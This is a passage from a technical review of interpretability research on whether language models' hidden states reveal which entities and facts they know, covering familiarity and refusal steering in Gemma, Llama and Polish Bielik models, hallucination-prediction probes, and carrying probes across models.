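The example of Leo Barnhorst, a player Gemma doesn't know, shows how much the result depends on α. The original model answered that he was born in Berlin. At α = 200, the model replied that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it couldn't find him. At 500, which is still within the chosen range, it began to describe him as a professional soccer player. At 1,100, it connected him with baseball.

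The near-total refusal in Gemma 2 2B was measured on questions about unknown entities, which the model should refuse. Only one example, a question about a famous basketball player, shows that steering makes the Gemma models refuse questions about entities they know. Llama 3.1 8B already refused many questions about unknown entities, so Ferrando and colleagues also included questions about known ones when they measured the increase in refusals mentioned earlier. Strengthening the known feature didn't reduce Llama's refusals. The effects on refusal were generally weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 2B.

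### How the features affect recall

Ferrando and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the separate units within each attention component. Some heads in the upper layers perform the last step of recall described earlier, extracting facts from the name. For instance, one head promotes the tokens "Clippers" and "Raptors" for Kawhi Leonard, who played for both teams. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown feature reduced their attention even to known names, and strengthening the known feature increased it.

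A control experiment compared each feature with ten random ones, using 100 prompts and a weaker push, to check that the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the hidden state. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons gave a statistically significant difference in the expected direction, averaged over the later heads.

| Model | Known feature raises attention | Unknown feature lowers attention |
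|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The top unknown feature in Gemma 2 9B barely worked, but the second-ranked one passed 9 of the 10 tests. So the separation score doesn't always rank the feature with the largest effect first. Size alone can't explain the weak result, because Llama 3.1 8B is nearly as large and passed every test.

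An unfamiliar name could lead to both a refusal and a failure to recall facts, because the model's later layers would extract less from the name. This would also make refusals harder to use as a check on knowledge, because if the feature for unknown names were wrongly active for a familiar one, the model might fail to recall facts that its hidden state still contained.

The features had less effect on Gemma's answers about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it gave "Yes" a higher probability than "No" even for unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown feature narrowed this gap for known entities, and strengthening the known feature slightly widened it for unknown ones.

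They also searched for features that separate right from wrong answers when the model doesn't refuse. In an older chat model, Gemma 2B, the best feature separated them with an AUROC of 0.73. It was active on text about missing information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. They read the feature after the whole question, so it may reflect what was asked about the entity as well as the entity itself.

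### What steering can establish

A feature that can trigger refusals when strongly steered may not be what triggers them without intervention. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) makes this distinction for the same pair of features in Gemma 2 2B.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) summarises one proposed account, in which a model refuses by default and features for recognised entities suppress the refusal. The model makes up an answer when something suppresses the refusal by mistake. This fits Gemma's behaviour, since it produced an answer about an invented basketball player after Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the known feature. It fits Llama 3.1 8B less well, because the same change didn't reduce its refusals.

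*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also found that the refusal direction breaks down into features of tone, including hedging, politeness and apology. Only one of these features, which produces the first word of the refusal, accounts for the direction's causal effect. Steering may therefore work partly by changing how a reply begins, with the model then continuing to match that opening. If so, a direction that controls refusals need not represent how much the model knows.

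### Polish models that almost never refuse

The Bielik models almost never hedged or refused, even though their hidden states separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, as described earlier. Brzezinka used Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify all 2,520 answers that the four models gave about famous, obscure and invented athletes. It classified 2,517 answers (99.88%) as direct assertions, two as refusals and one as a hedge, although two thirds of the questions concerned athletes who were obscure or didn't exist. Both refusals came from the 11B model, one about an obscure athlete and one about an invented one.

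The prompt told the models to answer in one sentence, which may have discouraged refusals. Brzezinka didn't try a version that invited them to admit ignorance. But with the same prompt, Gemma-4-12B refused all five times for 7 of the 42 famous athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 24 of the invented ones. The smaller Gemma-4 model didn't consistently refuse for any athlete.

Gemma-4-12B refused to describe seven famous athletes, and its hidden states suggest that it was less familiar with them than with the rest of the famous group. The dispersion measure separated them from the rest of that group with an AUROC of 0.96, though this estimate is imprecise because there were only seven refusals (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.00). The refusals may therefore have been appropriate despite the athletes' fame, which is mainly in Poland.

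Familiarity predicted refusals much less accurately among the obscure and invented athletes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6, whereas a probe on late layers reached 0.96 to 0.98. The late layers therefore contain information about the coming refusal that the familiarity score does not capture.

In the larger dataset of names from ten bands of popularity, Brzezinka compared the largest model from each of four families. Bielik 11B, Qwen3 14B and PLLuM 12B gave 1,600 answers each, a quarter of them about invented names, and never refused. Gemma-4-12B refused in 44% of its answers about real entities and 62% of those about invented ones.

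The type of entity made a much larger difference. Gemma refused in 58% of its answers about real athletes, 64% about writers and 52% about musicians, but only 3% about cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a policy of caution about biographies. Greater knowledge of cities doesn't seem to explain the gap. Gemma was mostly correct for only 13 of the 149 real entities it answered about, and it refused so rarely on the 60 real cities in the test that its answers about more than half of them must have been mostly wrong.

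The wording of the questions could still account for some of the difference, because the prompts asked "Who is" about people and "What is" about cities. Testing both types with the neutral wording from the first study would separate the two explanations. But the older Gemma 2B had a similar policy. It refused nearly every question about basketball players, so Ferrando and colleagues had to leave them out of their search for uncertainty features.

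### Pushing Gemma-4 towards familiarity

Brzezinka then tested whether changing familiarity would change Gemma-4-12B's refusals. The experiment used the original 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. Averaging the hidden states at layer 30 for the famous names, and subtracting the average for the other two groups, gave a direction d, scaled to length 1. During generation, Brzezinka added

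α · rms(h) · d, where rms(h) = ‖h‖ / √3840,

to the hidden state at every position in that layer. Here ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, which has 3,840 numbers. A positive α makes a name look more familiar, and a negative one makes it look less so. At α = −24, the added vector is 24/√3840, or about 39%, of the length of the hidden state. At α = 8 it is about 13%. These pushes are much smaller than the ones Ferrando and colleagues used, although they apply to every token and not just a few.

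| Athletes | Refusals, no change | Refusals, α = 8 | Refusals, α = −24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | not listed |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not listed |

Between these extremes, the refusal rate changed steadily with the size of the push. When Gemma stopped refusing, it wrote fluent biographies of people who were obscure or didn't exist. The results also held when Brzezinka sampled five answers per athlete with some randomness. Refusals averaged 98% for famous athletes at α = −24 and about 2% for the others at α = 8.

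As a control, Brzezinka repeated the experiment with three random directions of the same length. None produced a refusal in Polish, but this is weak evidence because they damaged the output so badly. Between 39% and 100% of the answers, depending on the dose, were empty, repetitive, not in Polish or a jumble of tokens. At the doses where the familiarity direction had its full effect, every answer failed in one of these ways, so the model couldn't have written a coherent refusal. The control does show that pushing the hidden state in an arbitrary direction doesn't cause refusals. As Brzezinka acknowledges, it doesn't show that familiarity is the only meaningful direction that would. A stronger control would use other meaningful directions, such as the difference between athletes and musicians, at doses that leave the text readable.

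The direction may also reflect more than familiarity. The famous athletes differ from the other two groups in popularity and perhaps in how their names are spelled, and a third of the names are invented. Brzezinka estimated the direction from the same athletes used to test it, which could exaggerate the effect. This is less of a concern because the direction separated famous athletes from the rest equally well on held-out names and on the names used to fit it, with an AUROC of 0.80. All the steering results come from one model and one type of entity.

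The largest gap in the evidence is whether this direction normally influences Gemma's refusals. It poorly predicted which obscure and invented athletes Gemma would refuse to discuss, yet pushing the hidden states along it removed all of those refusals. The push may move the hidden states further than natural differences between these names do. It also acts while the model is writing, whereas a decision based on familiarity could happen before the first word. Brzezinka suggests changing only the hidden states of the prompt, for athletes who were not used to fit the direction.

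A separate direction in layer 44, fitted to the difference between refusals and answers, had different effects. Pushing away from refusal reduced the refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 36%. Pushing towards refusal added only 5 to 7 percentage points for those groups and had no effect on famous athletes. The two directions are also far from parallel, with a cosine similarity of −0.14, compared with −1 for exact opposites. So the model can represent a name as unfamiliar along one direction and prepare a refusal along another, and it may connect the two only for some subjects.

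Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM may lack such a connection. Their hidden states differ between real and invented names, but nobody has reported whether shifting those states towards unfamiliarity would make the models refuse. If it did, the models would already have a connection that they don't normally use; otherwise, developers would probably have to create one through further training. Until these models start to refuse, their behaviour can't be used to check the knowledge estimate, because there is no variation in refusals for the estimate to correlate with.

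## Testing the estimate on new relations and on single facts

As Gottesman and Geva acknowledge, a knowledge estimate doesn't show which questions about an entity a model will get wrong. This is a serious limitation in practice, because people mostly ask one question at a time. Suppose a model answers four questions about each of two people:

| Question | Chemist | Singer |
|---|---|---|
| Where was this person born? | Right | Wrong |
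| What is this person's occupation? | Right | Right |
| Whom did this person marry? | Wrong | Right |
| Where did this person study? | Wrong | Wrong |

Per-entity accuracy is 0.5 for both people, so even a perfect probe on their names would give them the same score. Knowing that some relations are easier than others, as occupation is here, would help a little. But it wouldn't explain why the model knows the chemist's birthplace and the singer's spouse, but not the chemist's spouse or the singer's birthplace. To predict this, a probe needs information about the particular combination of entity and relation.

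Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) found in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* that Gemma 2 2B could recall some but not all of the tested facts for 1,865 of 3,669 entities (51%).

A rough calculation shows how much the gaps limit an estimate based on the name alone. It assumes that accuracy across entities follows a beta distribution, a common choice for values between 0 and 1, with the mean of 0.4 and standard deviation of 0.2 assumed earlier. A perfect estimate of each entity's accuracy, used as the score for every question about that entity, would then separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74. All of that separation would come from differences between entities, because questions about the same entity would get the same score, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 among them.

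### Reading the hidden state after the question

An alternative is to probe the last token of the question, where attention has brought together information about the name and the relation but the model hasn't started its answer. But this requires a separate estimate for each question, whereas a single estimate from the name covers them all.

This approach is older than KEEN. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe the method as similar to their own probe. However, it was tested on proprietary models, Anthropic didn't release the code, and the predictions carried over poorly to other kinds of tasks.

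In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (2024), Ji, Chen and colleagues tried the idea on a much wider range of tasks. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts from over 700 datasets in 15 categories, including question answering, translation and summarisation. A small nonlinear network then used the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the response would be faithful. Its accuracy averaged 84% across the categories, with 83% for question answering and 77% for translation. The prediction took 0.05 seconds per prompt, while writing a response of up to 50 tokens took 3.4 seconds.

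These figures probably overstate performance somewhat. Ji and colleagues scored each response with three automatic measures and labeled it faithful or hallucinated only if all three agreed. Responses with mixed scores, which are likely to be the hardest to predict, got neither label.

The network was less accurate on unfamiliar material. When trained on some question-answering datasets and tested on others, it was 73% accurate, though it reached 79% on a separate dataset of answers annotated for hallucinations. Its accuracy fell to 65% when it was trained on question answering and tested on translation, and to 37.5% when the two were swapped. Reversing every prediction in that last test would have given 62.5%, so either the network had learned something that meant the opposite in the new task or its cut-off was in the wrong place. AUROC could distinguish these explanations because, unlike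 accuracy, it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

Tamoyan and colleagues focused on single facts. They gave models statements such as "The director of the movie Inception is" and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token. The dataset covered footballers, films, cities and songs, with four relations for each. On test facts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.90 for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and 0.85 for Pythia 12B.

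That sounds like what the chemist and the singer require, but Tamoyan and colleagues labeled the facts in an unusual way. They counted a fact as "known" if more of the right answer's tokens were among the 500 that the model scored highest than among the lowest-scoring 30% of its vocabulary, and as "forgotten" if the reverse was true. A model can therefore "know" a fact and still answer wrongly, for example when the right answer ranks 400th.

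The rule probably also makes some relations much easier than others. For example, the digits of a film's release year will nearly always be among the 500 most likely tokens after "The release year of the movie Inception is", whether or not the model knows the year. A probe could then score well just by recognising the relation. The random split between training and test facts doesn't prevent this, because the same relations appear in both.

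Wang, Song and Ge (2025), in *Token Knowledge*, tested an even narrower prediction, whether a particular token will appear in the model's output. Training their probes on only a few dozen prompts raised accuracy from about 60% to over 90%. Because the probes predict what the model will write, using them to predict an error requires already knowing which token would be right.

### Transfer to new datasets

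Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran a stricter test of question-end probes. They trained on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested on datasets that each contain one kind of question: the country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, or the country that won an Olympic event. They also tested on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Their probe uses the difference between the average hidden states before right and wrong answers.

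For comparison, they trained a second classifier on the same right and wrong answers, but gave it only an embedding of the question instead of the tested model's hidden states. The embedding is a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model produces to represent the text. In each cell of the table, the first number is the probe's AUROC and the second is this classifier's.

| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Olympic medals | GSM8K |
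|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.88 / 0.67 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
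| Ministral 8B | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.60 |

On TriviaQA, a classifier given only the question predicted success better than the hidden-state probe in five of the six models, but the probe did better in all six on birth years and cities. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on patterns specific to TriviaQA, while the probe detects something about the model's own competence that carries over to other questions. Training the probe on about 160 questions gave robust results, and training it on 2,560 worked as well as using all 48,540.

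The transfer is impressive, but the probe may be using only what could be inferred from a name. In the cities dataset the relation never changes, so a probe can do well by ranking cities by familiarity. The same is true of people and their birth years. In the medals dataset, the answer depends on a combination of sport, event and year, so a probe can't rely on a single name. On that dataset, the probe scored between 0.04 lower and 0.06 higher than the question-only classifier, excluding Llama 3.3 70B.

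A better test for gaps like the chemist's and the singer's would compare only questions about the same entity, one answered correctly and one not. An estimate from the name alone would be the same for both questions and so score 0.5. Anything higher would have to come from the relation or its combination with the entity. Tamoyan and colleagues' 1,865 partly known entities would suit this test well, with labels based on the model's actual answers.

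The probe failed on GSM8K, where its AUROC stayed close to 0.5 however much TriviaQA data it was trained on. The same probe reached 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums such as 5 plus 2, so numbers themselves don't seem to be the obstacle. GSM8K's word problems take several steps, and a model may not have started on most of them by the end of the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest instead that models represent success at recalling facts and success at reasoning along different directions in their hidden states.

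Directions trained on the smaller datasets gave less consistent results. Some transferred well, but most were nearly at right angles to one another, which suggests that they captured features specific to each dataset. The cities and birth-year directions were an exception, perhaps because both depend on how familiar a name is to the model.

### Holding out relations

A name-only probe gives the same estimate for Napoleon whatever the question, so it can't adjust to a new relation. If it was trained on easy questions about countries and genres, its estimates will be too high for questions about spouses, even if it still ranks people correctly. In Gottesman and Geva's transfer from questions to biographies, the ranking was also reasonable, but the estimates were further from the true values.

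Question-end probes may just learn which relations are easy. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, separate information about the model from question-side information, such as topic, which anyone could get from the question without knowing which model will answer. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can do well by recognising history questions, but it will then wrongly predict failure on questions about historical figures the model does know.

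Faulty answer keys create a similar shortcut. ParaRel, a dataset of factual prompts, includes a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work and lists only "physics" as correct, although he was also a mathematician. Models will often answer such questions correctly and be marked wrong, so a probe can learn to predict failure for any question about someone's field of work.

To measure the effect, Seo and colleagues trained two probes to predict whether Llama 3 8B's answer would be right. One used Llama's hidden states just before it answered, and the other used embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. Sentence-BERT represents what a sentence is about well but is too small to store many facts, so the second probe should have access to little besides question-side information.

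Seo and colleagues then repeated the test with different topics in the training and test sets. For ParaRel, whose 31 topics are in effect relations, such as field of work, they used 15 for training and the other 16 for testing. Mintaka contains more complex trivia questions. "Explain" contains requests to explain an entity, such as Simone Biles or the Battle of Gettysburg, and a response counts as correct only if it has no factual errors.

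| Dataset | Topics in training and test | AUROC, hidden states | AUROC, question only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Same | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel | Different | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | Same | 0.771 | 0.667 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka | Different* | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 |
| Explain | Same | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain | Different | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

*Also without yes-or-no and numerical questions.

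On ParaRel, most of what looked like a model's knowledge of its own limits was available from the question alone. A tiny encoder without access to Llama's hidden states scored within about 0.06 of the probe. On new relations, the probe lost nearly half its advantage over guessing, but the test questions also changed, and the new ones may be harder to predict. Training a probe on the 16 relations used in the second test would show how much of the drop comes from a failure to transfer.

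The "Explain" results are the most relevant to KEEN, because only the entity's name varies in the prompt. When the test entities came from new topics, the AUROC fell from 0.847 to 0.686. KEEN's training and test sets contained the same types of entity, so its published correlations don't show how well it would work on new types.

Seo and colleagues also tried a much simpler predictor. They told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. On ParaRel with familiar relations, this predictor scored 0.692, far worse than the probe. With new relations it scored 0.731, slightly better than the probe, and combining the two raised the score to 0.761. They argue that the simpler predictor can't depend on details about the topic because a single number can't hold them.

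### Do the two kinds of information add up?

Seo and colleagues treat the difference in the last column as the contribution of information about the model:

contribution of the model ≈ AUROC(hidden states) − AUROC(question only).

They justify this by assuming that the score for both kinds of information together is roughly the sum of the scores for each. This can't be literally true for AUROC, because two useless predictors would each score 0.5, which would add up to a perfect 1. It is better to treat the difference as the gain from adding hidden states to the question. That gain is still hard to compare between datasets, because an increase of 0.06 is harder to achieve when the starting score is already close to 1.

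An alternative is to assume that the two kinds of information are independent and that each gives scores following normal curves with equal spread. Let z be the point at which a standard normal curve reaches a given AUROC, so that an AUROC of 0.84 gives a z of about 1. The squares of z then add up:

z²(both) = z²(question) + z²(model).

For ParaRel with familiar relations, z is 1.21 for the hidden states and 0.94 for the question. This leaves 0.77 for the model's part, which would give an AUROC of 0.78 by itself. With new relations, z is 0.53 for the hidden states and 0.19 for the question, which leaves 0.50 for the model's part, or an AUROC of 0.69. Because the difference between the hidden states and the question is larger with new relations, Seo and colleagues conclude that probes use more information about the model when topics can't help. Under these assumptions, the results suggest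 the opposite, since the model's part is smaller with new relations.

The question and the hidden state aren't quite independent. If a model knows a lot about sport, both the topic and the hidden state will indicate that it can answer a question about a footballer. Subtracting the score of a control that sees only the question attributes this shared information entirely to the question, which understates what the hidden state contains. The control may also be too weak, since a better encoder might get more from the question. The OpenAI embeddings that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used beat their probe on TriviaQA for most models, so using them as the control would make the model's contribution negative in those cases. But a large encoder has probably learned which names are famous, and fame is partly a property of the question and partly a clue to what any model knows. The result therefore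 depends on how much the encoder knows about the world.

### New entity types, wording and languages

Familiarity signals seem to transfer more easily than accuracy predictions. Brzezinka's probes for telling famous names from fabricated ones had an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 on categories they weren't trained on. Probes trained on one category of people (athletes, writers or musicians) and tested on another scored 0.985 to 0.998. The lowest scores came from probes trained on cities, which scored 0.64 on athletes in the 7B model and 0.65 on musicians in the 11B model.

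The different wording of the questions about cities caused most, but not all, of the problem with them. When both categories used the same neutral wording, a probe trained on writers scored 0.999 or better on cities in all four models. A probe trained on cities scored 0.98 on writers in the smallest model but only 0.82 in the largest. Brzezinka suggests that the hidden states for cities vary less, so a probe trained on them learns a direction that works less well for other entities.

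In a second study, Brzezinka translated the question from Polish to English ("Kim jest" became "Who is") but kept the name unchanged. Across four Bielik and two Gemma-4 models, probes trained in one language kept 96–101% of their AUROC in the other when tested on the same names they were trained on. On new names, probes kept 98–100% for the Bielik models but only 74–93% for the Gemma-4 models.

Percentages of AUROC understate losses, because a useless probe still scores 0.5. If a probe scored 0.95 in its own language, keeping 74% would mean an AUROC of 0.70, and its advantage over guessing would have fallen by more than half. So in Gemma-4, the first test may have partly measured the probe's memorization of particular names. Asking in English didn't improve Gemma-4's scores within a single language either, so the Polish questions weren't lowering them.

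These tests all concern whether a name is famous or fabricated. Tamoyan and colleagues tested how changes to the prompt affect a probe for single facts, using Gemma 2 2B and the labels described above.

| Change to the prompt | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Single quotation marks around the name | 0.88 |
| An unrelated sentence first | 0.87 |
| The same request first, as a question | 0.86 |
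| Facts about other entities first | 0.85 |
| Other facts about the same entity first | 0.77 |

Minor changes to the prompt reduced the probe's performance only slightly. Adding true statements about the same entity, such as a film's release year before a request for its director, reduced it most. Tamoyan and colleagues think the extra text dilutes the signal. Another possibility is that the added facts help the model recall the requested one. If the labels still came from the original prompt, some would then be out of date, and the probe's predictions would be scored as wrong where they correctly reflected the change.

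### Errors that come from strong associations

The tests so far treat all wrong answers alike, whatever caused them. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* divides errors into two kinds by how much the answer depended on the entity's name. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They chose these relations because a model can't easily guess the answers, which removes one of the shortcuts described earlier.

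For each question, they recorded the model's probabilities for the next token. They then blocked attention to the tokens of the name, so that later tokens could no longer draw on it, and recorded the probabilities again. To measure the change, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking and M is their average, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P‖M) + ½ · KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P · log(P/M).

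A model choosing between two names might give each a probability of 0.5 once attention is blocked. If it originally gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.10, using natural logarithms. If it originally gave them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is only 0.005, because the person's name made little difference.

The researchers set the threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. They call errors above it "associated", meaning the model relied heavily on what it had learned about the person and still got the fact wrong. Errors below it are "unassociated" and closer to guesses that would suit almost anyone. Llama answered 3,506 questions correctly and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

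The exact split is somewhat arbitrary. The threshold is the average for correct answers, so many correct answers must fall below it. Some errors counted as unassociated therefore depend on the name as much as an ordinary correct answer does, and a lower threshold would move them into the other group.

The researchers then tested how well several methods separated each kind of error from correct answers. The first method in the table uses the same kind of input as KEEN. The AUROCs are for Llama.

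| Method | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Every method worked well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones, in both Llama and Mistral. Asking Llama the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed had the same weakness, with an AUROC of 0.84 on unassociated errors and 0.62 on associated ones.

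Part of this contrast follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. They selected unassociated errors for their weak dependence on the name, so a probe on attention to the name was bound to detect them more easily. This is less of a concern for the name's hidden state, which the model computes before this attention takes place. The hidden state's average length was about the same for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors.

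The results also allow a fairer comparison with popularity than KEEN's, because AUROC depends only on rank and is the same whether or not page views are on a log scale. On unassociated errors, the name's hidden state scored 0.91, only slightly above the 0.87 for page views. On associated errors, page views were useless, while the hidden state was modestly better than chance. The hidden state therefore contains some information about accuracy that popularity doesn't, but not enough to rely on for a single answer.

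The paper illustrates associated errors with the false statement that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Obama's name appears with Chicago in a great deal of text, because he lived and worked there. If someone asks a model where Obama taught law, this association produces the right answer. If the question is where he was born, the same association can produce "Chicago" again, when the answer is Honolulu. (The paper's example of a true statement, that Obama studied in Chicago, appears to be an associated error of its own. He taught there, but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

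A name-only probe gives Obama the same high score for both questions, because models know a lot about him. A stronger or less noisy signal wouldn't help, since the strong association causes the error. A probe at the end of the question also has access to the relation, but in both cases it detects a familiar name, a large flow of information from that name and a confident answer. To catch the mistake, it would have to detect that Honolulu fits "born in" better than Chicago. If that information were easy to find in the hidden state, the model would usually have given the right answer, although models sometimes fail to output facts they have stored.

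Associated errors are more common for better-known people. In the least popular of three groups, Llama answered 5% of questions correctly, made associated errors on 1% and made unassociated errors on 94%. In the most popular group, it answered 52% correctly, made associated errors on 14% and made unassociated errors on 34%. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of all errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular group.

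A detector's overall AUROC therefore depends on whom the test questions are about. For a given detector, the AUROC on a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds, weighted by how common each is. The AUROCs for the name's hidden state are 0.91 and 0.65, so a test on obscure people would give about 0.91, and one on famous people about 0.83. Famous people probably make up a larger share of real users' questions than of a random sample from Wikidata.

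A knowledge estimate can still correctly predict average accuracy. If a model gets half of its answers about a famous person right, 0.5 is the correct estimate, whatever kind of errors it makes in the other half. But the errors that remain among people with high estimates are more likely to be associated errors, which a second check based on the model's hidden states or confidence will often miss.

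## Testing whether the estimate carries over to other models

In most tests so far, researchers trained and used a probe on the same language model. A new model then needs a new probe and a new set of marked answers, and the answers take much more work to produce. It would help if some of this work carried over to the new model.

The estimate could carry over to other models in three ways. The whole procedure could work when researchers repeat it on another model. A probe trained on one model could work on another model's hidden states. Or model A's hidden states could predict which questions model B will answer correctly. This third result would be partly bad news, because if A's hidden states predict this as well as B's own do, the estimate probably reflects how hard the questions are for language models in general rather than what B has learned.

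The procedure can be repeated on many models. Researchers have trained useful probes on GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Vicuna, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, although familiarity tracks popularity much better in some families than in others. Most of the newer probes use hidden states computed from the whole question, but *FacLens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also tested a probe on the last token of the name in four chat models, including Llama 3 8B. On PopQA, this name probe predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.79 for page views and 0.87 to 0.90 for a probe at the end of the question. On questions that people had typed into Google, the name probe's AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.64. This test differs slightly from KEEN's setting because the name appeared inside a question.

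### Why the weights can't simply be moved

Each weight in a probe belongs to one position in the hidden state. Llama 3 8B's hidden state has 4,096 positions and Qwen2 1.5B's has 1,536, so a probe for one doesn't fit the other. Equal lengths wouldn't help much, because training starts from random numbers and nothing determines which direction in the hidden state will represent familiarity.

Suppose two models have hidden states of two numbers each. Model A represents a famous name as (3, 1) and an obscure one as (1, 1), so a probe with weights (1, 0) scores them 3 and 1. Model B holds the same information in the opposite order, as (1, 3) and (1, 1), so A's probe scores both names 1. Swapping the weights to (0, 1) makes the scores 3 and 1 again.

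In real models the two sets of coordinates differ by much more than a swap, so researchers have to estimate the translation. They run both models on the same texts and fit a linear map from B's hidden states to A's:

h_A ≈ M·h_B + c.

Putting this into A's probe, which has weights w, gives

w · h_A ≈ (Mᵀw) · h_B + w · c.

The new weights for B are therefore Mᵀw. The last term is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Fitting the map requires only text, with no questions or marked answers.

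### Carrying a probe across with a map

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three models from different families. They fitted the maps on 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, using each sentence both whole and cut in half. They also asked each model 4,000 PopQA questions and collected six answers to each question. They counted a question as unknown to a model if none of the model's six answers was right. The probes read the last token of the prompt.

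| Probe from | Used on | AUROC, carried probe | AUROC, model's own probe | Agreement on unknown questions (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.910 | 0.945 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | 0.897 | 0.933 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.870 | 0.915 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B | 0.892 | 0.933 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.893 | 0.915 | 0.60 |
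| Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.928 | 0.945 | 0.65 |

A carried probe lost less than 0.05, even though the maps explained only 48–70% of the variation in hidden states on new neutral text. Probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 86–91% of their advantage over guessing when Sadeghi and Becker carried them into Gemma using Mᵀ, but at most 17% when they instead multiplied the probes' weights by the map from the other model to Gemma.

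The PopQA result is less impressive because the carried probe may mostly predict whether the other model will decline to answer. The prompt allowed "I don't know", and the models gave that answer to 57–78% of the questions. These replies make up 68–92% of the unknown cases.

The other difficulty is that a carried probe estimates, from B's hidden states, how A's probe would have scored the question. If the same questions are hard for both models, this estimate will predict B's failures without detecting anything specific to B. Kappas of around 0.6 indicate only moderate agreement, but a graded measure of difficulty can predict B's failures better than a list of A's failures can. Sadeghi and Becker don't report results for a text-only classifier trained on A's labels and tested on B's, which would show how much of the AUROC comes from difficulty alone.

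Transfer seems easier between related models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a learned linear map to transfer probes between two small Pythia models. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) compared two unrelated models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, by scoring how strongly their attention heads track whether an answer is faithful to a supplied text. The two models' scores had a correlation of only 0.10. Rotating one model's coordinates onto the other's raised the correlation to 0.31, still lower than between models from the same family.

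### Adapting a probe without new labels

Wang and colleagues took a different route. Their probe first turns the hidden state into a shorter list of features, z, and then classifies the features. Results were poor when they applied a probe trained on one model directly to another. So they retrained it with two goals: to predict the first model's marked answers, and to make the features look alike for both models. In the version that worked best, the penalty for a mismatch comes down to

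‖ average z in model A − average z in model B ‖².

Adapting a probe to a new model requires that model's hidden states for the training questions but none of its answers. The adapted probes worked well on the new model, particularly when the original and new models were similar in size. A single probe trained on labeled data from all four models did about as well as four separate probes.

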